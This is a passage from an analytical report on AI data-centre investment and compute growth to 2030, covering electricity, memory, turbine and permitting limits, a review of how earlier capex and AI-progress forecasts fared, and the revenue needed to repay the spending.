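Unlimited AI labour for half of all tasks would therefore only double or triple output at first. Doubling over ten years is still growth of 7 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent for the world economy recently. Potlogea and Ho find growth of 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, even after including slower adjustment by workers, uncertainty among investors and weaker incentives for research. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to US GDP over ten years, which in this formula corresponds to automating about 2 per cent of tasks.

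Baumol effects alone therefore do not rule out a very large return on compute. The two sides disagree more about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon. GATE provides no independent evidence on this, because its automation thresholds are inputs.

### Slow adoption and short-lived chips

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That gap is consistent with Epoch AI's tests on its own work.

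Slow adoption hurts investment in chips more than it hurts AI's long-run value. GATE assumes that compute depreciates by 30 per cent a year, so no more than about 5 per cent of the chips installed today would be left after ten years. If companies need that long to reorganise around AI, the chips' owners will have to recover their cost from more ordinary uses. Early spending on research keeps its value better because good algorithms do not wear out.

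Supporters of rapid investment can reply that an AI able to do a whole job would require less reorganisation than a new tool, since a company could assign it work much as it would a new employee. Adoption seems to have been rapid inside OpenAI, where the average engineer was using the company's coding agent, Codex, for most AI work by December 2025, and the legal, finance and recruiting departments were doing the same by about April 2026. But OpenAI's staff have unusual expertise and a strong incentive to use their own product. Hospitals, courts and construction companies will probably take much longer to adopt AI.

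### What company leaders say they want to build

Several company leaders have said they intend to build on a scale closer to the investment in GATE than to today's spending, but they don't have contracts or financing for the full amounts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similarly large forecast in 2024, projecting a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030.

In September 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. That would be 52 GW a year, more than the world's estimated 44 GW of AI capacity today. At $40 billion per GW it would cost about $2.1 trillion a year, twice what the world spends now but less than a tenth of GATE's $25 trillion.

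Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that the company's cloud business, AWS, could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and could have a trillion dollars of annual revenue in five to ten years. Its revenue is now running at $184 billion a year. Reaching a trillion would take annual growth of 40 per cent over five years, or 18 per cent over ten. AWS grew by 39 per cent in the latest quarter, so it could meet the ten-year target without growing any faster, though few businesses of that size have grown by 18 per cent a year for a decade.

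Elon Musk wants to put AI computing in orbit, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight. In February 2026 he described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year to add 100 GW of AI capacity annually. Dylan Patel argued in a March interview that chips in space would not happen this decade. If Patel is right, the plan will have little effect on how much compute exists by 2030.

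## Studies of power, chips, memory and permits as limits

A company with money and customers still needs electricity, chips and permission to build before it can open a data centre. Studies of these limits usually measure either how much suppliers can produce in a year or how long buyers have to wait. Analysts need further assumptions to turn those measures into gigawatts of AI capacity, and they disagree about which limit matters most.

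### The International Energy Agency's projections

*Energy demand from AI*, published by the International Energy Agency in April 2025, estimated that all data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. It projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3 per cent of the world's electricity. The agency also modelled three other cases, which differ most after 2030.

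| Case | Main assumption | Electricity use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, with suppliers and grids able to keep up | Over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Industry forecasts of server shipments | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | The same demand, but better software, chips and buildings | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains | About 700 TWh |

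In the IEA's Lift-Off case, electricity use triples by 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. The base figure is derived from the IEA's statement that Lift-Off is about 45 per cent higher than the base case.

A year later, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimated that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030, almost the same as the earlier projection. Companies had greatly increased their spending plans, but the IEA judged that shortages of equipment and grid connections would offset the effect until 2030. It now considers the Lift-Off case less likely in the near term but sees more room for rapid growth after 2030.

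The agency's model starts from industry forecasts of server shipments over the next five years. In the base case, yearly accelerator shipments rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17 per cent a year. The projection is therefore mainly a forecast of server supply and only partly a test of whether power plants and grids can keep up.

### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing terawatt-hours a year by 8.76 gives average power in gigawatts. The IEA's 950 TWh for data centres of all kinds is an average of 108 GW. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh of that, an average of 53 GW.

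Capacity has to be larger than average use. Epoch AI considers it typical for average use to be 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so an average use of 53 GW requires 66 to 88 GW of AI capacity. That is less than the 100 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI found plausible, about half of McKinsey's 156 GW and about a quarter of the 300 GW that Europe 2031 implies.

The IEA's estimate that AI-focused sites used about 150 TWh in 2025 agrees with the other evidence. The same method converts it to 20 to 30 GW, close to Epoch AI's estimates for that year. The IEA differs on future growth, because its projection implies that electricity use at these sites will rise only about 25 per cent a year after 2025, down from the 50 per cent it found for that year.

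That projection looks too low. Today's capacity of roughly 44 GW would use about 270 TWh a year if it ran at 70 per cent, which would leave room for growth of only 15 per cent a year until 2030. The base case also implies $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion a year, which is only a little more than the four largest spenders plan for 2026. The projection would be right only if physical limits stopped spending from growing almost immediately.

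### Grid connections

A company that wants grid power for a data centre applies to the grid operator, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load and what upgrades they would need. In many places the wait for a connection is five to ten years, according to the IEA, while a data centre takes two or three years to build.

Large customers in Texas, about three-quarters of them data centres, had requested 63 GW by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record peak demand was 85 GW. As McKinsey found elsewhere, many such requests are duplicates or speculative, so the queue of requests is a better measure of how overloaded the grid operator is than of how much will be built.

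Worldwide, the amounts of electricity are manageable. The IEA expects data centres to account for slightly less than 10 per cent of the growth in electricity demand by 2030. If AI capacity reached 300 GW, the world's electricity supply would have to grow about a quarter more than the agency expects. That would be difficult in four years, but the concentration of data centres in a few places is a greater difficulty.

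In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure strain on regional power systems by dividing each region's projected data-centre demand in 2030 by its generating capacity. The ratio approaches 0.5 in Ireland, exceeds 0.25 in Oregon and stays below 0.1 in Texas and Japan. They take a ratio above 0.25 as a sign that a region may need new transmission lines or extra plants for peak hours. The projections cover only six companies, whose electricity use grows to about twice its 2024 level, or slightly more, by 2030, so the ratios probably understate the strain, especially in Texas.

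High electricity prices should attract new power plants, but may not do so quickly. PJM runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, an area that includes the well-known cluster of data centres in Northern Virginia. Its forecast of demand for 2028–29 rose by about 2 GW, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 GW of new supply for that year, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026).

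Their explanation is that a new plant takes years to build, its owner cannot undo the investment, and the extra supply lowers the price that the owner's existing plants receive. An investor may therefore stop building while demand is still rising.

Crosier and colleagues' model of the Texas market also suggests that data centres would keep growing in a power shortage while other users cut back. In the model, data-centre demand grows by 6 GW a year and other demand by 3 per cent. If nobody built new supply, the wholesale price would double from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in ten years. The result depends on the assumption that ordinary customers stop buying at $70 and data centres only at $150. Those prices were not measured, but it is reasonable to expect AI companies to outbid most other customers for scarce power, because electricity is a small part of their costs.

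Builders can also avoid the queue. Some choose regions with spare capacity or build next to an existing power plant. Others accept a connection that the operator can interrupt when the grid is busy, and use batteries or generators during those hours.

### Gas turbines and on-site power

The most direct way for a data centre to avoid the queue for a grid connection is to generate its own electricity. Nearly all the data centres that do this burn natural gas, and nearly all are in the United States. A site in Tennessee ran on more than 400 MW of gas turbines until it got a 150 MW grid connection, then scaled them down.

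The IEA counted 5.6 GW of on-site gas plants under construction and more than 70 GW in development, but February 2026 satellite images of 50 GW of these projects showed that builders had not broken ground on three-quarters of that capacity. The total also depends on which plans count. In a June presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI*, the IEA's Kauf (2026) gave only 47 GW for the United States.

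Turbines are scarce. The IEA puts the wait for one at about five years, and Crosier and colleagues put it at five to seven. American buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025, a little over 40 per cent of the world total. That implies worldwide orders of about 130 GW, but the leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year. Only about a tenth of the American orders were directly for data centres, so AI is not the main cause of the shortage worldwide, although utilities ordered more turbines to serve regions where data centres are growing.

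An on-site plant also has to be larger than the load it serves. A gas turbine is available only 85 to 95 per cent of the time, whereas data centres usually aim for at least 99.999 per cent. A 1 GW site without a grid connection therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. It also needs batteries, because AI chips can start and stop work at the same time, which changes the load faster than turbines can respond. In one documented case, power use in part of a training site rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, while a fast gas turbine can change its output by only about half its capacity in a minute.

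After allowing for spare turbines, the IEA expects on-site gas to meet 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand by 2030. In the United States that would cover 6 to 13 per cent of the growth in capacity, so most new sites will still need the grid.

The extra cost of on-site power is unlikely to deter many builders if it lets them open a year earlier. On-site power using less reliable turbines costs about $180–220 per MWh in the United States, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in Texas or Louisiana. A 1 GW site running at 70 per cent of capacity would pay about $1.2 billion a year at $200 per MWh and $0.4 billion at $60. The difference is roughly a tenth of the annual cost of owning and running a gigawatt of AI computing.

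### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip can work only as fast as it receives data. High-bandwidth memory speeds up that supply by stacking memory chips and placing them beside the processor. The leading GPU systems of 2023 had less than 150 gigabytes of it, and the IEA expects those of 2027 to have more than 1,000. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more for AI leaves less memory for phones and computers.

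Demand for memory overtook supply in the second half of 2025. The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and that stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. TrendForce's figures for long-term contracts, given earlier, show a smaller rise by early 2026, but TrendForce expects prices to keep rising throughout the year.

Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The industry is probably close to that limit. If sales of AI compute have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chip makers will sell about 29 million H100e in 2026. Those chips would need 24 GW of IT power at the 1,210 H100e per megawatt of Nvidia's GB200 generation, although many will not be running until 2027.

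Including cooling, 25 GW of servers would need about 30 GW of facility power. Adding that much to today's 44 GW would increase capacity by about two-thirds in 2027, and compute would grow faster because newer chips do more per watt. If the annual ceiling never rose and no chips were retired, the world would have about 165 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2030. That is slightly more than McKinsey's base case but about half of what Europe 2031 implies.

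The IEA says the 25 GW ceiling is broadly in line with its base case. Yet at 30 GW a year, AI capacity would in 2028 pass the 66 to 88 GW calculated above, unless many new servers replace old ones or draw much less than their rated power.

Buyers facing a memory shortage can do little except pay more, which draws factory capacity away from phones and computers, or keep old chips running longer. Memory makers are building new factories, but each takes about two years to bring into operation, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

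### Packaging and lithography

Packaging is the last stage of chip production, in which a manufacturer encloses the finished silicon and connects it to power and cooling. AI chips need advanced packaging, which places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. The IEA identifies packaging as one of the main limits in 2025 and memory as the limit that emerged next.

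Recent shipments suggest that packaging has become less of a problem. Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's TPUs between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would have been hard if packaging capacity were fixed. But Broadcom may have taken capacity that other chip designers wanted, so one company's growth is weak evidence about the whole industry.

Lithography, which prints the circuits onto silicon, comes much earlier in production. Europe 2031 estimates that ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines could print enough chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI capacity from 2026 to 2031. That averages 130 to 145 GW a year, about five times what memory now allows.

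Lithography machines also make processors for phones and computers, and some of the memory. Lithography would limit AI as much as memory does now if AI received only about a fifth of the machines' output. It is therefore unlikely to hold back the buildout in 2027, but it could around 2030 if memory makers expand quickly and AI companies want several times as many chips.

### Which limit binds first

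Crosier and colleagues argue that the electricity grid increasingly constrains AI. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects American power supply to keep up and says chips and memory are the tighter limits. The IEA lists both kinds of shortage without ranking them.

For 2026 and 2027, the evidence favours Patel. Memory inventories have fallen to a few weeks' supply and prices have soared. If power were the tighter limit across the industry, chips would pile up in warehouses and their suppliers would have to cut prices. Builders short of power can also use gas engines, fuel cells or batteries, or build in another state, but an accelerator without fast memory is of little use.

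Access to electricity still determines which companies can use their chips and where. Oracle blamed energy delays when it sent its force majeure notice for the Stargate site in New Mexico. A company with chips but no electricity may have to rent space from a competitor, even if there is enough of both worldwide.

The order could reverse later in the decade, because new memory factories will open while most of the easy sites, with spare grid capacity or a power plant next door, will already be taken. Patel's view applies to the United States, and grids elsewhere may be slower to adapt. On-site gas is much less attractive in Europe, where the IEA puts its cost at $190–300 per MWh, compared with about $150 for industrial power from the grid.

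### Labour and late delivery

Labour is harder to measure than turbines or memory. Large sites in the same region compete for the same electricians and pipefitters. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so the number of qualified electricians cannot grow as fast as orders for chips. Builders can bring in crews from other states, pay workers more or have factories assemble large sections of a building. A shortage of workers is therefore more likely to delay sites and make them more expensive than to prevent them.

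Late deliveries have had only a small effect on the largest companies' accounts so far. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion, about 3 per cent of its planned spending. It did not say whether its late suppliers were waiting for workers, power or equipment.

### Local opposition and political limits

Residents object to data centres mainly because of electricity bills and the local environment. The independent market monitor for PJM attributed 40 per cent of the costs in PJM's December 2025 capacity auction to data centres that companies expected to open in 2027 and 2028. In parts of New Jersey, household bills had already risen by 20 per cent, and both candidates for governor campaigned on the issue in 2025.

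The research group Data Center Watch, which the IEA cites, counted 20 American projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. At $40 billion per GW, that is about 2.5 GW in three months, a significant amount. But some of these projects will still open, only later, and a developer that loses one site often applies for another.

Developers are still planning new data centres in the United States despite efforts to pause or ban construction. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* lists $160 billion of projects due to start there in the fourth quarter of 2026. At least 37 states were also encouraging construction with tax incentives in late 2025.

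Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for only 200 MW, while southern Malaysia, just across the border, has become part of the same regional hub. A ban in one county or state would probably move construction elsewhere similarly. A national ban would be harder to avoid, especially in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

Proposals to pause the development of more advanced AI would instead limit what companies may do with their computers. A pause in training would free chips to serve customers, so in the short run it could reduce the need for new sites without leaving existing ones empty. The longer-term effect would depend on whether investors still expected better models to bring in much more revenue.

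Governments can also restrain building because they fear waste. In China, senior officials including the president have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and the IEA reports that developers there have cancelled many projects.

### The 2026 Gulf conflict

The war in the Middle East has partly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. The IEA calls the result the "largest energy shock in history", according to the climate journalist Evans (2026), in *IEA*. The shock has affected data centres in three ways.

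The first is the price of power. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) found that disruption to gas markets had raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, but still forecast that global electricity demand would grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026. Since chips and buildings cost AI companies far more than electricity does, higher gas prices alone are unlikely to stop many projects.

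Helium is a more specific risk. Chip factories use it to cool equipment and prevent contamination, and the most advanced factories have no equally good substitute. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply before the war damaged its plants. Chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, had been buying more than half their helium from the Gulf. They have been drawing on stocks and buying from other suppliers. Sales of AI compute were still growing quickly in the third quarter, so the shortage does not appear to have cut output much.

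The conflict also threatens construction in the Gulf itself. The Middle East had almost 10 GW of planned data centres in early 2026, about ten times its existing capacity, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that data centres have been targets in conflict zones. Most of the projects were at an early stage, which makes them easier to move or cancel. Losing all 10 GW would remove about 6 per cent of the 165 GW that memory supply might allow in 2030, or less if the companies built elsewhere.

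### Delay and a smaller total in 2030

Some limits only delay a data centre, while others reduce how much companies can build by 2030, depending largely on whether suppliers can expand in the remaining four years.

| Supply | Usual time to deliver | When an order placed at the end of 2026 would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| New memory factory | About 2 years | Late 2028 |
| Transformer | 2–3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
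| Gas turbine | 5–7 years | Late 2031 to late 2033 |
| Grid connection in a slow region | 5–10 years | Late 2031 to late 2036 |

Memory is probably the tightest limit now, but new factories can still relieve it in time to affect the 2030 total. Orders already placed largely determine how many large gas turbines will be running by then. A company that needs more power in 2030 than it has arranged will have to rely on faster options, such as small gas engines, batteries, solar panels and interruptible grid connections.

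A limit's effect also depends on how long it lasts. If companies are adding 30 GW a year, a single six-month delay to every project leaves capacity 15 GW short at the end of 2030, and the delayed sites open by mid-2031. A shortage that holds additions to 20 GW a year from 2027 to 2030 leaves capacity 40 GW short, and the gap keeps widening until the shortage ends.

A delay at one site may not reduce total compute, because its chips can go to another site that has power. But a delay can do more harm than the lost months alone if the building becomes outdated or investors cut their plans, as Goldman's analysts warned could happen.

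## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Some forecasts of the buildout are now old enough to compare with results. A fair comparison has to use the same companies, years and units, and to distinguish forecasts that events have proved wrong from those that forecasters have only revised.

### Forecasts of spending

In November 2025 the Swiss bank UBS expected global AI capex of $423 billion that year, $571 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2030. It had just raised the first two figures from $375 billion and $500 billion, and its *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* called the new ones "realistic rather than overly bullish". Epoch AI now puts the 2026 total at close to $1 trillion. The two may define AI spending differently, but UBS also expected growth of only 35 per cent in 2026, while the four largest spenders plan to increase their spending by about three-quarters.

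Wall Street analysts made a similar error. Their consensus estimate of AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). The July level suggests that the estimate covers the four largest spenders. If so, analysts began the year expecting spending to grow by 17 per cent, after it had grown by two-thirds in 2025. Repeating the 2025 growth rate would have given about $690 billion, roughly 5 per cent below the companies' current guidance. Analysts made much of the correction when the companies announced their budgets, which already totalled more than $640 billion after the January results.

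TrendForce has revised its forecast for 2026 repeatedly since it first appeared in TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025).

| Date of forecast | Companies | Capex in 2026 | Growth on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | Over $520bn | About 24% |
| November 2025 | 8 | Over $600bn | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | Over $710bn | 61% |
| May 2026 | 9 | $830bn | 79% |
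| Early August 2026 | 9 | $887bn | About 90% |
| October 2026 | 9 | $957bn | 106% |

The first increase came within a month, after the large American companies reported their results, according to DRAMeXchange's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025).

The dollar figures exaggerate the error because TrendForce changed which companies it counted. DRAMeXchange's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) left out ByteDance, which TrendForce had added by May. The growth rates imply that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. The first forecast's growth rate of 24 per cent would bring that to about $575 billion. The latest forecast is two-thirds higher than this, whereas the raw figures show an increase of 84 per cent.

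TrendForce's latest forecast may be too high. If all nine companies increased their spending by three-quarters, as the four largest plan to, the total would be about $815 billion, close to the May forecast.

### How much of the revision is price

TrendForce has raised its forecast for AI server shipments much less than its forecast for capex. In October 2025 it expected shipments to grow by more than 20 per cent in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth*. By August 2026 it had raised that to nearly 31 per cent, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Over the same ten months, it raised its forecast of capex growth from 24 to 90 per cent.

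Those figures imply that capex per AI server will rise about 45 per cent in 2026, whereas TrendForce first expected it to stay almost flat. The ratio is crude, since capex also pays for buildings and ordinary servers, and newer AI servers do more work than older ones. But it suggests that forecasters misjudged the cost of each AI server more than the number of servers.

The latest revision for 2027 has even less to do with the quantity of equipment. In October TrendForce raised its forecast of capital spending growth that year from 50 to 60 per cent. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) gives three reasons: higher expected prices for complete systems, component shortages that push up quotes, and suppliers demanding advance payment. The first two raise the price of the same equipment, and the third brings payments forward.

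Price rises for standard server memory are slowing. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and rose by more than half in the second, but that TrendForce expects a rise of only 3 to 8 per cent in the fourth. TrendForce also expects the contract price of high-bandwidth memory to rise by 70 to 140 per cent in 2027, which could still push spending up.

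Dell'Oro made the largest revision to a forecast for 2030. In January 2026 it expected the world to spend $1.7 trillion on data centres of all kinds in 2030 alone, and by July it expected more than $3 trillion. According to TelecomTV's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026), Dell'Oro attributes the increase to higher spending plans at the hyperscalers, higher projections of power capacity and higher commodity costs, but does not say how much each contributed. It also added a category for AI labs and specialist cloud companies, which may have widened the forecast's coverage.

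Even Dell'Oro's new forecast implies a sharp slowdown in spending growth. Dell'Oro thinks the four largest American companies could account for about half of the total, or $1.5 trillion, roughly twice their planned capital spending for 2026. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 20 per cent a year. Dell'Oro warns that growth also depends on whether companies can sustain the investment and get enough power and equipment (Lagonsin, 2026, *Dell'Oro lifts data centre capex forecast on AI demand*).

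### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. Its compute forecast, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), is one of the few detailed enough to check year by year. Dean calculated growth in the world's AI compute as:

growth in chip efficiency × growth in chip production = 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25 a year

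Efficiency here means computing speed per unit of chip area, which had grown 1.35-fold a year according to Epoch AI. For production, Dean examined three stages of the supply chain: making the silicon, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the output of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, so silicon production for AI had plenty of room to expand. Packaging and memory had less. Dean expected factories to double their capacity for both each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gives yearly growth of about 1.65-fold.

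Growth of 2.25-fold a year from 10 million H100e in March 2025 gives about 93 million by the end of 2027. Dean rounded this up to 100 million, partly because he expected AI to help design better chips in 2027. After 2027, he expected a shortage of silicon to slow growth in production to about 1.25-fold.

Dean's H100e is practically the same unit as Epoch AI's. The table compares the forecast with the estimates given earlier. The compute figures for 2026 assume that sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

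| | AI 2027 forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, end of 2025 | 18m H100e | 20m sold, 12–16m running |
| Compute, end of 2026 | 40m H100e | About 49m sold, 31–39m running |
| AI power capacity, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |
| AI power capacity, end of 2026 | 29 GW | About 44 GW already |
| World AI data-centre spending, 2026 | $600bn | Close to $1tn |

Dean's compute forecast was close for 2025 and seems to be on track for 2026, though growth has been slightly faster than he expected. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year.

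But he greatly underestimated how much power and money this compute would take. He assumed that a data centre would need 750 watts for each H100e in 2025, but Nvidia's GB200-generation chips need about 1,150 watts at a typical site, and older chips need more. Like TrendForce, he forecast the amount of equipment much more accurately than its cost.

The forecast of 100 million H100e is still plausible. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chip makers will have sold about 120 million by the end of 2027, and 78 to 98 million of those would be running. However, limited memory supply could keep the total below the forecast. If it limits the industry to 25 GW of new servers in 2027, and new chips are 40 per cent more efficient than the GB200 generation, sales that year would be about 42 million H100e. That would bring the total sold to about 90 million, with fewer running.

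### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) forecast that the compute in the largest training cluster would grow by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, a year. At that rate, the largest cluster would grow from 100,000 H100e in 2024 to a million in 2026, when it would draw about 1 GW. By 2030, it would cost more than a trillion dollars.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was accurate if all the chips at one site count as a cluster. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s and 1.2 GW of IT power, and the record for compute at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, almost exactly the rate he forecast. However, he was forecasting training clusters, and Colossus 2 may never have used all its chips for a single training run.

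At $38 billion per GW of IT power, the forecast trillion-dollar cluster would have about 26 GW, 21 times the power of Colossus 2. To reach that by the end of 2030, the power of the largest cluster would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year, slightly slower than its recent rate of 2.3-fold. The forecast is therefore in line with the recent trend, but it requires one project to cost more than the whole world is spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

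Aschenbrenner's forecast of total investment was too low. He put investment at about $150 billion a year in 2024 and expected about $500 billion in 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's summary of his essay *Situational Awareness*. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is twice as high. Aschenbrenner also expected annual shipments of tens of millions of accelerators by 2026. About 29 million H100e is within that range, but the range is so wide that the forecast was hard to get wrong.

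Some of the essay's other predictions are harder to grade. Readers of *How did Leo do*, a 2026 review on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed its verdicts, especially the one on open-source models.

### Forecasts of AI progress and revenue

Demand for compute depends on what AI can do, so forecasts of AI's abilities matter too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results. The forecasters included AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. Todd also scored his own predictions, from a March 2025 article and from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined that August.

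| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
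| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months. Todd attributes his own errors partly to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

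Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Revenue, however, has grown faster than in the scenario, which gave the leading AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's revenue was then about $65 billion a year.

These results support Todd's conclusion, but less strongly than the number of forecasts suggests, because a single burst of progress could make everyone who expected a slower pace wrong on several measures at once. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts on the panel were within the range he gave.

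Forecasters did better in another comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast in a survey was 40 per cent for FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7. The median was also close on most of the other tests, though it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. So "almost everyone" is too strong for forecasts made one year ahead, when people had recent results to work from.

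Todd's revenue forecast will probably turn out too high. His median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest, were together taking in about $131 billion a year by their latest figures. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

### Forecasts that were too high

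Forecasts of when particular projects will open have often been too optimistic. The Stargate partners planned to invest $500 billion in four years. By November 2026, nearly halfway through that period, the project's working capacity was worth about $48 billion at $40 billion per GW. That is about a tenth of the plan, although building has started at other sites. OpenAI has also scaled back its longer-term plans for compute.

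Supply problems have caused smaller forecasting errors. I-Connect007 reported that TrendForce lowered its forecast for growth in AI server shipments in 2025 to about 24 per cent after chip delays and export restrictions. Dean expected a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP to finish by May 2025, but the largest known run from that year, Grok 4's, was half that size.

Forecasts of electricity demand have a longer record of overestimates. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that computers and the internet could use half of America's electricity within a decade. Their actual use never came close to that share, and the IEA expects data centres to use less than 3 per cent of the world's electricity even in 2030. In 2020 the energy researcher Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in Science that data centres' computing work had grown more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity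 use had risen only about 6 per cent. Better chips and a move to large, efficient sites had offset nearly all the extra electricity that the added computing would have needed.

Efficiency gains are not offsetting growth the way they once did, because sales of AI compute are growing much faster than chips' efficiency. But requests for grid connections can still overstate demand. A utility that had planned for every request in AEP Ohio's queue would have built far too much capacity.

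### Why the revisions keep going up

Forecasters who made full use of what they knew would revise their forecasts down about as often as up. TrendForce raised its forecast five times in a row, which suggests that it adjusted too slowly, probably because it waited for companies to announce their plans. This is a reason to be sceptical of any forecast that assumes an abrupt slowdown in 2027 without evidence of cancelled orders.

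The record of earlier forecasts is weaker evidence about 2030, partly because the forecasters all rely on the same companies' guidance and so make much the same mistake. A forecaster who has learned to extend the trend will also miss the year it breaks, as people who forecast internet traffic for telecom companies did around 2000.

Upward revisions to spending forecasts also do not show that the spending will be profitable, because they measure cost, not revenue. Dean expected the world to spend $600 billion in 2026 on about 25 million H100e, or $24,000 each. Current estimates are close to $1 trillion for about 29 million, or about $34,000 each. If the chips last equally long, each H100e must bring in roughly 40 per cent more revenue to cover its purchase price and its share of the building.

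Revenue forecasts are more relevant to whether the investment will pay, and companies have beaten many of those too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is already about 45 per cent above what superforecasters expected for the end of 2026. But TrendForce's capex estimate is two-thirds above its first forecast, so spending has surprised investors at least as much as revenue has.

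## Whether revenue can repay the spending, and who bears the losses if it cannot

Revenue can grow quickly and still be too small to repay what companies spent to earn it. How much revenue they need depends on the cost of the equipment, the return investors expect and, above all, how many years the chips generate income.

### The yearly revenue that $1 trillion needs

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centres, about what the world is spending in 2026. Two-thirds pays for chips and other computing equipment, and one-third for buildings and power supply that last 20 years. If investors want a 10 per cent return and get their money back in equal yearly amounts, an asset that lasts *n* years has to bring in:

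yearly revenue = cost × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻ⁿ)

| Life of the chips | For the chips | For the buildings | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $268bn | $39bn | $307bn |
| 5 years | $176bn | $39bn | $215bn |
| 7 years | $137bn | $39bn | $176bn |

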